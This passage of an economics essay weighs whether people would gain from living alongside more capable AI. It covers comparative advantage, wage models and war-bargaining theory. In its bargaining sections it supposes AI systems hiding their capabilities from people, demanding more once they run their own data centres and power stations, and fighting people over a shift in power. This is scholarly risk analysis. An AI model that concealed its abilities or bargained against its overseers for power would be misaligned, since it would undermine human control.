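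The increase came from new inventors whom the émigrés attracted to their fields. Most of these inventors had never before held a patent in any of the 166 classes. Established US inventors did not become more productive.

American mathematicians fared less well when Soviet mathematicians came to the West after 1991 with theorems and methods that were new to their American colleagues. Borjas and Doran studied the effects in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*. According to a 2012 summary by the NBER, the research institute that issued the paper, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and about 30 percent of them settled in the United States. The Americans whose work overlapped most with theirs then published much less than expected from their earlier careers, and many moved to weaker universities or stopped publishing early. The newcomers'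 papers made up for the loss, but total output did not rise substantially.

The likely reason is that mathematics had a roughly fixed number of research jobs and journal pages, so each newcomer who took a post left one fewer for everyone else. Chemistry had room for newcomers to bring in more newcomers. Still, a count of papers can't rise much if journals print the same number of pages, however good the new theorems are. Neither study measures how the discoveries affected people outside the field, such as patients who took a new drug.

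Both groups of émigrés were capable but had little power. The chemists needed visas and jobs, and American employers could turn them away. The chemical company Du Pont rejected Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish. Their story is good evidence that a country can gain from people who are better than its own at something difficult, but it provides no evidence about newcomers who could overrule their hosts.

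### How late and how fully ideas arrive

An idea that anyone could use may still take generations to reach everyone. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, followed 25 technologies, from the spinning machinery of the 1770s to the internet, across 139 countries. For each technology they plotted its use over time, such as the number of telephone lines relative to the size of the economy. The curves have much the same shape everywhere, but some start later because the technology took longer to arrive, and some level off lower because the country used it less intensively once it had arrived.

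The delay between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country averaged 42 years, but it shrank over time, from 130 years for spinning machinery to 14 for mobile phones and 6 for the internet. It shrank faster in non-Western countries than in Western ones. Late arrival still accounts for a significant part of the widening income gap between rich and poor countries in the nineteenth century, when delays were long.

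In the twentieth century the income gap between Western and other countries widened because poorer countries fell behind in how much they used the technologies that reached them. On average, non-Western countries used these technologies 47 percent as intensively as Western ones. Their relative use falls by about half a percent for each year later that a technology was invented, or about 40 percent over a century. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri calculate that differences in the spread of technology account for about three quarters of the growth in that gap.

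They do not try to explain why use diverged. Their measure of intensity combines everything that might hold a technology back, including taxes, interest groups, lack of credit and lack of roads for cars. Romer's theory suggests that a shortage of trained people is another obstacle. Putting ideas to work takes such people, and a country with too few of them may not grow at all, however many good ideas exist elsewhere.

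People outside the West became richer over those two centuries, in large part because they could use inventions they didn't have to make themselves. But they also became much poorer relative to the West.

### Roads, grids and networks

Infrastructure is harder to share than ideas. A capable neighbour's road may be open to everyone, and one more car barely delays anyone when the road is half empty, but at rush hour every extra car slows the others down. The owner can also charge a toll, which is difficult to do with a recipe once people know it.

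A large new user of an electricity grid can lower or raise its neighbours' bills, depending on the grid's spare capacity and who pays for any expansion. Suppose a town uses 60 megawatts from a grid that can carry 100 and costs $9 million a year to maintain, with users paying in proportion to what they draw. If a data centre moves in and draws 30 megawatts, it pays a third of the cost, and the town's bill falls from $9 million to $6 million. If the data centre draws 70 megawatts instead, the grid needs extra lines. If those lines cost another $12 million a year, the town pays about $9.7 million, more than it did before the data centre arrived.

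Builders also design infrastructure for their own purposes. A railway from a mine to a port is of limited use to a village where the trains don't stop. But people often find uses that the builder did not have in mind. The British chose many of the railway lines in colonial India for military reasons. Even so, Dave Donaldson's *Railroads of the Raj* (2018) found that when a line reached a typical district, real income from farming there rose by about 16 percent. The US military built the satellite navigation system GPS for itself, but anyone with a receiver can now use it free of charge, without taking anything away from other users. Until 2000, however, the US government deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate than the military one, and foreign users could do nothing about it.

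An AI with its own aims would need power stations, cables, mines and chip factories, and people could use some of these if they were allowed to connect to them. The AI would not need hospitals, drains or farms. The less its needs resembled people's, the less of its infrastructure would happen to be useful to them. Some of it could also take up land that people need for food, since wheat can't grow on land covered by solar panels.

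### Conditions for a benefit

A weaker party benefits from an invention only if it survives, gets access to the invention and can use it. Its gains must also exceed what it loses when the inventor bids against it for scarce inputs.

The studies of innovation assume that people survive. They cover firms and countries where inventors had no reason to get rid of their customers and usually could not have done so. High returns to society therefore don't show that people would survive alongside more capable AI systems. Spillovers are benefits that the inventor does not receive, so while they give people a good reason to want capable neighbours, they give an indifferent agent no reason to leave people's property alone.

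Weaker parties can get the results of an invention most easily when somebody publishes them, and AI had already produced some clear public benefits this way by the end of 2026. Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). The US National Hurricane Center counts it among its best tools. Michael Lowry, in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), reports that up to early September the model also predicted the paths of that season's storms better than the center's own official forecasts, by as much as 30 percent at five days. Once the center issues a warning, the warning can reach a million people on a coast at the same cost as reaching one, though an extra day's notice is most useful to people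 who have a car and somewhere to go.

A new algorithm is an even purer case. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method for finding a minimum spanning tree, which is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as the least cable needed to join a group of villages. Its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, and it makes no random choices. Computer scientists had wanted such a method for decades. They wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", as Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Any programmer may now use it without anyone else giving anything up, though the immediate savings will probably be small because existing methods were already almost as fast.

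In both cases, people chose the problem and an AI did the thinking. Both are examples of cheap cognitive labour and are weaker evidence about agents that choose their own problems.

AI companies can also keep their most powerful models to themselves. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that both companies have models far more powerful than those available to the public. Many of their employees no longer believe that these models can be released safely, and staff are debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. If the employees are right, withholding such a model may protect the public. A company can also publish a cure without releasing the model that found it. But outsiders would then get only the inventions the company chose to share, and only the company would have the skill that produced them. Much of what outsiders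 gained would therefore depend on who owned the company.

People's ability to use ideas may decline if AI advice becomes good enough. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, give the example of an investor, who needs both general knowledge about shares and bonds and particular knowledge, such as how much risk they can stand. People tend to learn both at once, and the general knowledge they gain adds a little to what everyone shares. An AI adviser that supplies the particular answer removes much of the reason to study.

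An investor who studies, like Romer's inventor, receives only a small part of the value of what they add to shared knowledge. People therefore cut back on study by more than is good for everyone together, even though each may be right to study less. In the model, shared knowledge then shrinks, which makes study even less rewarding. If people are quick to reduce their effort and the advice is accurate enough, shared knowledge eventually falls to zero. A moderately accurate adviser can therefore leave people better off in the long run than a highly accurate one. Acemoglu and colleagues consider making the advice less accurate on purpose, but they find that better ways of pooling what people learn always help.

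This is a mathematical model, though some evidence supports it. Acemoglu and colleagues point to a fall in activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, as people turned to AI instead. Fewer questions need not mean less knowledge, since AI may be handling the routine ones. The more serious doubt is that the basic model assumes only people produce new knowledge, whereas the spanning-tree algorithm came mainly from an AI. When Acemoglu and colleagues allow AI systems to generate some knowledge, the collapse is no longer complete. People might then have excellent ideas that few of them understood, and they would have to rely on AI systems to apply and check them. Khanna, Putterman and Song could still verify and simplify the proof. If nobody could do that, people would benefit from the idea only while the AI systems were reliable and willing to help.

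Competition for inputs is already visible in the market for memory chips. The research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of the available manufacturing capacity, as Android Authority reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29 percent more in 2026 than in 2025, and sales of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. AI companies have outbid the makers of cheap phones for chips. Many of the world's poorest people would use a cheap phone to reach an AI doctor or receive a storm warning, so they may lose access to these inventions as well as to the phones.

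High prices encourage manufacturers to build more factories, which is how earlier memory shortages ended. This one may end the same way, unless demand from AI grows as fast as supply. The supply of land is harder to expand, and so is the supply of electricity in the short run.

A household gains financially from AI if it saves more by using it than it loses to higher prices. Suppose it spends $100 a month on electricity, and AI saves it $40 a month on medical and legal advice. If demand from data centres raises its electricity bill by 30 percent, it is still $10 a month better off. If the bill doubles, it is $60 a month worse off, and a neighbour with the same bill who never uses AI is $100 a month worse off. Whether either can afford the higher bill depends on their other income, which for most people means wages.

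## Does comparative advantage guarantee that people gain from trade with AI?

In 1817 David Ricardo showed that a country can gain from trade even with a neighbour that is better at producing everything. Economists use this result to answer the fear that nobody will hire people once machines do everything better. The result is correct, but it supports a much weaker conclusion than people often draw from it.

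### Hotdogs and buns

Suppose two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Freedonia is faster at making both.

| | Time to make 10 hotdogs | Time to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Without trade, Freedonia needs 6 × 3 + 4 × 2 = 26 hours to make 30 hotdogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania needs 10 × 3 + 10 × 2 = 50. If they trade, Freedonia can make 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, Sylvania can make 45 hotdogs and no buns, and they can swap 30 buns for 15 hotdogs. Each country still has 30 of each, but Freedonia has worked 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

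Freedonia has an absolute advantage in both goods, since it needs less labour for either. But in the time it takes to make a hotdog, Freedonia could have made 2.25 buns, while Sylvania could have made only 1.5. Sylvania gives up fewer buns to make a hotdog, so it has a comparative advantage in hotdogs.

Both countries gain at any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hotdog. At two buns, Sylvania saves five hours and Freedonia saves one. If they trade the same 15 hotdogs at 1.6 buns each, Sylvania saves one hour and Freedonia saves 2.6. Ricardo's law gives the range of possible prices, but the price they settle on within it determines how they divide the gain. Trade also doesn't make wages equal. At two buns per hotdog, an hour's work is worth two buns in Sylvania and 3.75 in Freedonia.

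If Freedonia became a thousand times faster at making both goods, the range of prices at which both countries gain from trade would stay the same, and Sylvania could do as well as before. But if Freedonia could make either batch in one hour, making a hotdog would mean giving up 1.5 buns in both countries, and neither would gain from trade. A huge lead in capability therefore doesn't ruin the weaker country, but that country gains from trade only if the lead is larger in some goods than in others.

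The law of comparative advantage proves that a party can do at least as well with trade as without it, provided that it keeps its land, tools and time and is free to refuse. Such a party would turn down any offer that left it worse off. These conditions may not hold against a stronger party, which may be able to take what it wants instead of buying it.

Ricardo's law compares trade with no trade at all, which is a very low standard for most individuals. A translator who lives in a city would probably starve if she had to make everything she used. If her clients switch to an AI, they gain and she may lose nearly all her income. She is still no worse off than she would be in total isolation, but she will compare her income with last year's. People as a group have a much better alternative, because they could go on trading with one another if they kept enough land, energy and machinery to do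 so.

### A wage too low to live on

Ricardo's example includes hours of work but not the cost of keeping the workers alive. A human body uses about 2.4 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of energy a day. If a machine could do a day's human work with 0.1 kWh, and energy cost ten cents per kWh, the energy for that work would cost one cent. Ignoring the cost of the machine itself, no employer would pay a person more than one cent for the same work. Even if food energy were as cheap as electricity, which it isn't, a day's food would cost 24 cents, or 24 days' wages at that rate.

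This person still has a comparative advantage in something and can find a job, but the job pays one cent a day. Higher energy prices would not help. At $10 per kWh, the wage would rise to a dollar a day, but the price of a day's food would rise to $24.

Someone who owned a field could ignore the machines and grow potatoes. But if machines can use sunlight to make something much more valuable than potatoes, their owners will bid up the price of the field. A farmer who owns the land would benefit, but the higher rent may ruin a farmer who leases it.

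Much the same happened to horses. By rough counts, the United States had about 20 million horses in 1912, 4.5 million in 1959 and around 6.65 million in recent years. The world's horse population has fallen by some 40 percent since 1890, and Europe's by about 90 percent. Horses could pull carts as well after the car arrived as before, and they would still have been worth using if they had needed little enough feed. But for most owners, a horse's work was no longer worth the feed it needed every day.

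Unlike horses, people can refuse a bad bargain, retrain for other work and vote. They also own all the AI systems that exist today, whereas horses never owned any engines. But these differences protect people mostly through property and politics, which Ricardo's law takes for granted. The partial recovery in the number of American horses is a more direct reason for hope. It came largely from people who enjoy riding, for whom a faster machine is no substitute for a horse.

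### Why AI's time might stay expensive

The economist Noah Smith thinks most people could have well-paid jobs even if AI became better than they are at everything. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, an essay that disputes this view, quotes his argument at length. Smith argues that something, perhaps the supply of chips, will always limit the number of AI systems. A chip used for an hour on somebody's tax return can't be used for cancer research during that hour, so the more valuable the research is, the more is lost by using AI for tax returns.

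Suppose an AI running on one chip can do an accountant's daily work in an hour, but could earn $500 in that hour by designing drugs. Because the AI is so valuable in drug design, a client would have to pay at least $500 for it to do the accounting, so the accountant could charge nearly $500 a day despite being far slower.

This argument has some historical support. Machines now do most of the tasks that people did in 1800, yet workers still receive somewhere around half of national income. As farms and factories became more productive, people spent the savings on other goods and services, which created work for those who supplied them. Machinery also made many of the remaining human tasks more valuable. But earlier machines each did a limited range of tasks, so displaced workers could move to others. An AI that could do everything would compete with them in every new occupation.

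The argument also depends on what is scarce. If chips limit the number of AI systems, high demand for AI raises wages without making food more expensive, because people don't need chips to live. If energy or land is the limit, that demand also raises the cost of living. Smith grants that AI owners could bid up the price of energy until most people could not afford fuel or food, but he expects governments to prevent this with taxes or limits on AI's energy use. The essay correctly replies that this argument relies on politics rather than comparative advantage, though governments may well do as Smith expects.

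The high opportunity cost of AI would protect the accountant only while chips were scarce, and a chip that earns $500 an hour gives companies a strong reason to build more. They will use the first ones for the most valuable work and later ones for less valuable work. If chips become so plentiful that an hour's use costs $2, the accountant can charge only $2 a day.

The essay also objects that most jobs use valuable inputs, which an unskilled worker can waste. Suppose an AI chef can turn $50 of ingredients into a meal worth $80, while a human cook makes one worth $45. The restaurant would lose $5 on the human's meal even if the cook worked for nothing. This can't happen in Ricardo's example, where labour is the only input. It may also take longer to explain a job to a person than to have an AI do it.

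Some work is valuable because a person does it. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for many years, but people still pay to watch humans play. Buyers may also prefer a human priest, athlete or companion. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, suspects that people overestimate this preference. He imagines an AI therapist that is available at any hour, never tires and has the combined skill of the world's best therapists, and he doubts that patients would insist on a human instead. He may be right about therapy, where patients mainly want to get better, but the argument works less well for sport, since a machine that could outrun every sprinter would not make the Olympics more exciting.

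People may also keep some work as supervisors. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes supervisors who check what AI agents produce, because mistakes can create legal liability, and who decide what the agents should aim for. It calls the human advantage "strictly provisional", since AI systems are getting better at simulating the world and predicting the effects of their actions.

### Could we trade with ants?

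Grace instead estimates what it would cost to hire ants. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, or about $3 of sugar. She allows $5 to tempt them away from foraging. She thinks a colony of that size could clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria every day, judging by how quickly meat ants strip a carcass. A human cleaner costs about $35 an hour, so the cafeteria would save money.

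People and ants could both benefit from even a very simple bargain, in which the ants left a house in return for a plate of honey in the garden. People can't make this deal because ants can't understand an offer, and they may not be able to remember an agreement for five minutes. AI systems can talk to people, so the usual reason for not trading with ants would not apply to trade between people and AI.

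Grace concedes that people could become less useful to AI than ants could be to people, because ants can do many things that people can't, while AI systems may eventually do everything that people can. She adds that AI might become very powerful well before then, in which case people would still be useful in various niches for a while.

Ants could also live on what they earned from trade, because they eat so little. A million ants could feed themselves if their combined labour were worth $5 a day, which would not support one person in most rich countries. Grace notes that a creature with no skills can still offer to get out of the way. But people would get paid for that only while they could be a nuisance, which depends more on their power than on what they can produce.

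### What happens to wages

Benzell and Fradkin suggest in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* that Restrepo's model can be read as a formal version of the argument about ants. Restrepo assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as computers being able to do every kind of valuable work, given enough computing power, or "compute". He also assumes that the supply of compute keeps growing.

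A worker in this economy is worth whatever compute their work saves. If it would take $60 of compute to replace an hour of a nurse's time, a hospital will pay the nurse up to $60. It will not pay more, however rich everyone else becomes. In the simplest version of the model, output is eventually

Y = A(Q + H),

where Q is the stock of compute, H is the amount of compute that would be needed to replace all human work, and A is the output from each unit. Workers receive AH. Their share of income is therefore H ÷ (Q + H), which falls towards zero as Q grows. Restrepo cites estimates of up to 10¹⁸ operations a second for a human brain and 10⁵⁴ for the computing power that civilisation might one day have. On those figures, eight billion people would earn less than one part in 10²⁶ of all income.

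Restrepo explains why AI would not leave any essential task entirely to people, though someone who knows Ricardo's law might expect it to. If people alone grew food while AI made everything else, the economy would produce more and more of everything except food. It could keep growing only if AI produced food too.

This is consistent with Ricardo's law. In the example above, Freedonia makes both goods because Sylvania is too small to supply all the hotdogs. If Freedonia's producers compete, the price settles at their own cost of 2.25 buns per hotdog, and Sylvania gets the entire gain from trade. Like Sylvania, Restrepo's workers get the entire gain, which is the value of the compute they save, but that value may be small.

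Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much after AGI as they did before. He imagines moving a small cross-section of the workforce to a zone without AGI, where they could work as before and earn their old wages. In a competitive economy, the workforce as a whole must earn at least that much outside the zone, because otherwise moving them would raise total output. But particular workers can lose a great deal, and the argument assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needs land and energy, it has to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo expects AGI to increase the supply of both, and he calculates that wages and rents together would still rise, but workers who own no land would not receive the rents.

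Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, describe Restrepo's economy as a "possible — and radical — future". Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, focus more on the years before it arrives. They divide all work into small tasks, each of which is needed for the others to be useful. Machines can do the simpler tasks and gradually become able to do more complex ones. Wages depend on whether automation pushes workers into fewer tasks faster than investment in machines makes the remaining human tasks more valuable.

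With the values that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, output is

Y = 0.5 ÷ [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L],

where Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is the stock of capital, such as machines and buildings, and L is the amount of labour, which they set at 1. The formula holds until Φ reaches K ÷ (K + L). From then on there are more than enough workers for the tasks that still need them, and an extra worker adds no more to output than an extra unit of capital. The wage is what one more unit of labour would add.

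| Tasks that machines can do | Capital | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 4.6 | 2.14 | 1.40 |
| 80% | 4.6 | 2.79 | 0.62 |
| 80% | 18.4 | 6.69 | 3.58 |
| 100% | 18.4 | 9.70 | 0.50 |

The economy starts with machines able to do 61 percent of tasks. If that rises to 80 percent and nobody builds more machines, output rises but the wage falls by more than half, because displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks. If capital also quadruples, human work becomes the bottleneck again and the wage rises to two and a half times its starting level. But once machines can do everything, the wage drops to its lowest level, 0.50, however much capital there is, even though output is at its highest. With the original capital, the wage would have reached that level when machines could do 82 percent of tasks.

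Korinek and Suh simulate automation at several speeds. If it continues at roughly its historical pace and some tasks always remain for people, output and wages both grow by about 2 percent a year. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another simulation, AI quickly automates a large share of tasks but leaves many harder ones. Wages collapse at first, then begin to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

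These collapses don't contradict Restrepo's guarantee, which is relative to wages in an economy with no compute. In Korinek and Suh's model, people working without capital would also earn 0.50. Workers can therefore lose nearly two thirds of their present wage and still earn at least as much as if machines had never existed.

Scarce natural resources make the outlook for wages worse. Korinek and Suh add to their model a fixed resource, such as land or minerals, that receives a tenth of all income. In this version, even at the historical pace of automation, wages peak after about ten years, and labour is no longer scarce after 25. But societies could reserve some jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges. Enough of these "nostalgic jobs" would keep wages growing even if machines could do everything.

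Two newer models suggest which workers might lose first. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), wages fall during the transition for workers whom AI can replace and rise for those whose skills go into producing AI. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models an AI that only matches the average person in competence and in coordinating with others. All fourteen people in its model economy keep their jobs, but the wages of specialists fall from 4.15 to 2.90 and those of coordinators from 2.41 to 1.30. Wages fall because companies can copy the AI, and the extra output lowers the price of what people produce.

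### Money that never comes back

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which weaker agents may gain nothing from a superintelligence because they choose not to buy from it.

The model has a fixed amount of money, which agents spend either on their own products or on those of others. Each dollar brings the buyer a fixed benefit that depends on the seller. Agents care only about their average benefit in the very long run, so they have to consider where their money ends up as well as what it buys today.

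Suppose Ann gets a benefit of *a* from each dollar she spends on her own products and *b* from each dollar she spends on Bob's, and that Bob spends all his money on hers. If she also spends all her money on his products, each of them holds half the money in the long run, and she gets *b* ÷ 2. If she stops buying from him, all the money eventually flows to her, and she gets *a*. So she buys from Bob only if *b* is at least twice *a*. Bob reasons in the same way, so they trade only if each gets at least twice as much benefit from a dollar spent on the other's products as from a dollar spent on their own.

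Cai and colleagues then consider two powerful AI agents and two people. Any buyer gets more for a dollar from either AI than from either person, so the AIs never buy from the people. If the people bought from the AIs, their money would go to the AIs and never come back. So in every equilibrium, the people trade only with each other or rely on themselves, and the AIs do the same.

There are good reasons to doubt that real economies work like this. In the model, Ann gets twice as much from her own production if she holds twice as much money, but extra cash does not help anyone bake more bread in their own kitchen. The model would also rule out the trade in hotdogs and buns, even though it clearly saves both countries time. An hour's work in Sylvania buys two buns with trade instead of 1.5 without it, a gain of a third, which is well short of the doubling the model requires.

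Prices in the model also never change. In a real economy, if people lost money to the AIs, they would have less to spend, and the prices of what they sell would fall until the AIs found something worth buying. Cai and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the AIs offer better value per dollar in everything. They plan to study different kinds of products, a growing supply of money and agents who care about the short term. The last could matter a great deal, since someone with a fatal disease would gladly give up all their money for a cure.

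Even if the model were right, people would be no worse off than without the AIs, so long as they kept their land and energy. They could also use any inventions that reached them for free. But Cai and colleagues reasonably ask what people would sell to AI systems to pay for what they bought. At present people own the AI systems, so the money returns when the owners spend it on things that other people make.

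### Missing office jobs

By late 2026, American office work was showing some of the changes that the wage models predict. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports on a study by RAISE US, which Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, helped to found, and the Burning Glass Institute. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, roughly 1.5 million fewer than if their 2005 to 2019 growth trend had continued. Their number has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that most of the shortfall came from employers not hiring people, rather than from people losing their jobs.

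The timing fits several explanations. April 2023 came five months after the release of ChatGPT, but also a year into a steep rise in interest rates and soon after many companies had hired unusually large numbers of people during the pandemic. The researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of the hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The size of the gap also depends on the assumption that white-collar employment would otherwise have kept growing at its old pace.

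Entry-level jobs provide somewhat better evidence that AI is involved. In the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements aimed at beginners was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. Higher interest rates alone would not obviously cause that difference. But the average includes the boom years, and if these industries hired unusually many beginners then, the share would look low now even without AI.

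Graduates were already having more trouble finding work a year earlier. According to Bloomberg's *One in Four Unemployed Americans Has a College Degree, Most Ever* (2025), their unemployment rate rose by half a percentage point in the year to September 2025, while the rate for less educated workers rose little or not at all. Still, only 2.8 percent of graduates were unemployed, and their record share of the unemployed is partly due to more Americans having degrees.

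The 4.4 million new jobs elsewhere fit both optimistic and pessimistic predictions. An optimist would expect people who can't find office work to move into whatever they do relatively well, but workers also move between tasks in Korinek and Suh's model, including in the simulations where wages later collapse. We would learn more from what the people who would once have become junior analysts or programmers now earn in other jobs, because in *Organizing Intelligence* everyone's pay falls even though nobody becomes unemployed.

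## When do unequal parties bargain, and when do they fight?

Ricardo's law assumes that people can refuse a trade and keep what they have. A stronger party may be able to take it by force instead of trading, but even the winner of a fight loses something, so both sides have a reason to make a deal.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why wars happen at all. If both sides know that a war will destroy lives and wealth, they could agree beforehand to roughly the division the war would produce and avoid those losses.

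### The bargaining range

Suppose two people can share $100 if they agree on how to split it. Either can start a fight instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning all the money. A fight is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each person. This is their outside option, meaning what a party gets if it refuses a bargain. Any split that gives each person more than $30 is better for both than fighting. Fearon calls the set of such splits the bargaining range.

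The same reasoning works for unequal parties. Let a stronger party S and a weaker party W dispute a total of 1. S would win a fight with probability p, and fighting would cost them c_S and c_W. Fighting is therefore worth p − c_S to S and 1 − p − c_W to W. If y is W's share in peace, S prefers peace when 1 − y is more than p − c_S, and W prefers it when y is more than 1 − p − c_W. Both prefer peace when

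1 − p − c_W < y < 1 − p + c_S.

The width of this range is c_S + c_W, so there is always some bargain that both sides prefer to fighting, however unequal they are. But inequality moves the range, so even the best bargain W can get may be a bad one. If S has a 60 percent chance of winning and fighting would cost it 0.2, W can get at most 0.6. If S has a 99 percent chance and fighting would cost it only 0.02, W can get at most 0.03.

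W's own losses from fighting make it willing to accept less but don't raise the most it can get. W's best hope is to increase S's losses from fighting, which Fearon measures relative to the value of the prize. A stronger party that badly wants the weaker party's land therefore has a low c_S even if it expects heavy losses.

Growth could make people far richer than they are now even if they held only a very small share of the economy. If the economy grew 100-fold, 3 percent of it would be three times everything that exists today. This assumes that the cost of fighting grows along with the economy. If that cost stayed the same during that 100-fold growth, the largest share people could get would fall to about 1 percent, or roughly everything that exists today.

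People would be in a far better position if growth depended on their cooperation. Suppose the total reaches 100 in peace but stays at 1 in a war. With a 99 percent chance of winning, the stronger side, S, expects only 0.97 from fighting, so it would give the weaker side, W, up to 99 of the 100 units to avoid a war. An AI that could produce the growth without people would not have this reason to be generous.

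### Why bargains fail

A bargain can fail because each side has secrets and a motive to bluff. If both people in the $100 example feel certain of winning, each expects $80 from a fight, and no split gives both that much. Fearon's historical example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better spies and knew how much its own army had improved, but it couldn't correct the Russians' mistake. The Russians had no reason to believe boasts, and a convincing account of Japan's plan would have helped them counter it.

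People and an AI could misjudge each other in the same way. An AI might hide what it can do, and people might hide how they plan to shut it down. Either side could then refuse an offer it would have accepted if it had known the truth.

Parties that hide nothing from each other can still end up fighting if one of them can't make its promise binding, which is called a commitment problem. Fearon describes two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. People often keep their word because they expect to deal with each other again, but that doesn't help here because whoever is killed can't retaliate.

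*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) traces several kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power. Suppose people would have a 70 percent chance of winning a war against a group of AI systems this year, but only a 30 percent chance from next year on. The winner would control everything, but the war would permanently reduce annual income by a fifth. If people attack now, they can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 percent of a peaceful world's income. If they wait, the AI systems could expect the same 56 percent from fighting and won't settle for less, so people can hope for at most 44 percent.

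A permanent division of 60 percent for people and 40 percent for the AI systems would be better for both than a war now, which would give the AI systems only 24 percent on average. The AI systems would promise to accept this division, but nothing would stop them from demanding more next year. People who foresaw this would attack now, perhaps by switching the systems off.

The AI systems could try to buy peace by giving people all of this year's income. Whether people would accept depends on their discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much next year's gain counts today. In this example they would attack if it is above about 0.79, because a single year's gift wouldn't make up for the permanent loss. For very patient parties, Powell's condition for war becomes simple. If D is the rise in the growing party's chance of winning and d is the share of income that war destroys, war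 follows when

D(1 − d) > d.

Here D is 0.4 and d is 0.2, so the left side is 0.32 and war follows.

A gradual shift in power is easier to bargain over than a sudden one. If people's chance of winning fell from 70 to 30 percent in five equal yearly steps, D would be only 0.08 each year and the left side 0.064, well below 0.2. The AI systems could then offer people enough each year to make waiting better than war. Delaying the same sudden shift by a few years would not prevent war, because patient people would still have reason to attack just before it came. Bargaining would therefore be harder if AI systems improved noticeably every few months.

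Powell shows that two other situations can produce a similar shift. In one, striking first brings a large advantage, so a party that holds back hands that advantage to its opponent. In the other, a concession makes the other side stronger, as when a country gives up a mountain pass that its army needs for defence. Letting an AI run its own data centres and power stations might be a concession of this kind. People might be willing to allow that much and no more, but they would have to consider what the AI could demand once it ran those facilities.

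### The paradox of power

The chance of winning also depends on how hard each side fights. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, observes that poorer or smaller combatants often improve their position relative to richer or larger ones, because they have more to gain from fighting and so put relatively more into it. Hirshleifer uses the same idea to explain why politics often redistributes income from the rich to the poor. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) cite Vietnam as a notable case of a small nation defeating a larger one.

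A small example shows how this works. Suppose a rich side has 90 units and a poor side has 10. Each chooses how much to spend on fighting, and they then divide whatever is left. As Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, notes, economists have usually assumed that success depends on the ratio of the resources that the two sides commit. If they spend F_R and F_P, let the poor side's share be

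F_Pᵐ ÷ (F_Pᵐ + F_Rᵐ),

where m measures how decisive the conflict is. When m is 1, spending twice as much as the opponent wins two thirds of the total. When m is 4, it wins 94 percent. The table shows what happens if each side spends whatever is best for itself given what the other spends.

| Decisiveness (m) | Rich side spends | Poor side spends | Poor side's share | Poor side ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
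| 1 | 21.6 | 10 | 32% | 21.6 |
| 2 | 22.4 | 10 | 17% | 11.2 |
| 4 | 19.2 | 10 | 7% | 4.8 |

The poor side spends everything it has on fighting and lives on what it wins. In the top row, it ends up with more than twice the wealth it started with. The rich side could outspend the poor side by much more, but every unit spent on fighting leaves less to divide, and the rich side bears most of that loss because it gets most of the total.

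In the bottom row, the poor side loses ground, as Hirshleifer's theory predicts for very decisive conflicts. A war would be very decisive if one side could disable the other's communications and weapons within hours. The example also assumes that a unit of spending is equally effective for both sides. If an AI could achieve with one unit what takes people fifty, fighting harder would do people little good. Even when the poor side gains, the conflict destroys about a third of what the two sides had.

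The paradox is therefore most relevant to an early, fairly weak AI, which might have much less than people but be willing to stake all of it. Later the positions could reverse. People would then be the desperate side, but their desperation would help them only if they could still do damage.

### Contracts with AI

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that the law could make peace between people and AI more attractive than war. They would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as corporations already can. They propose these rights to keep people safe, and their argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious or deserve kindness.

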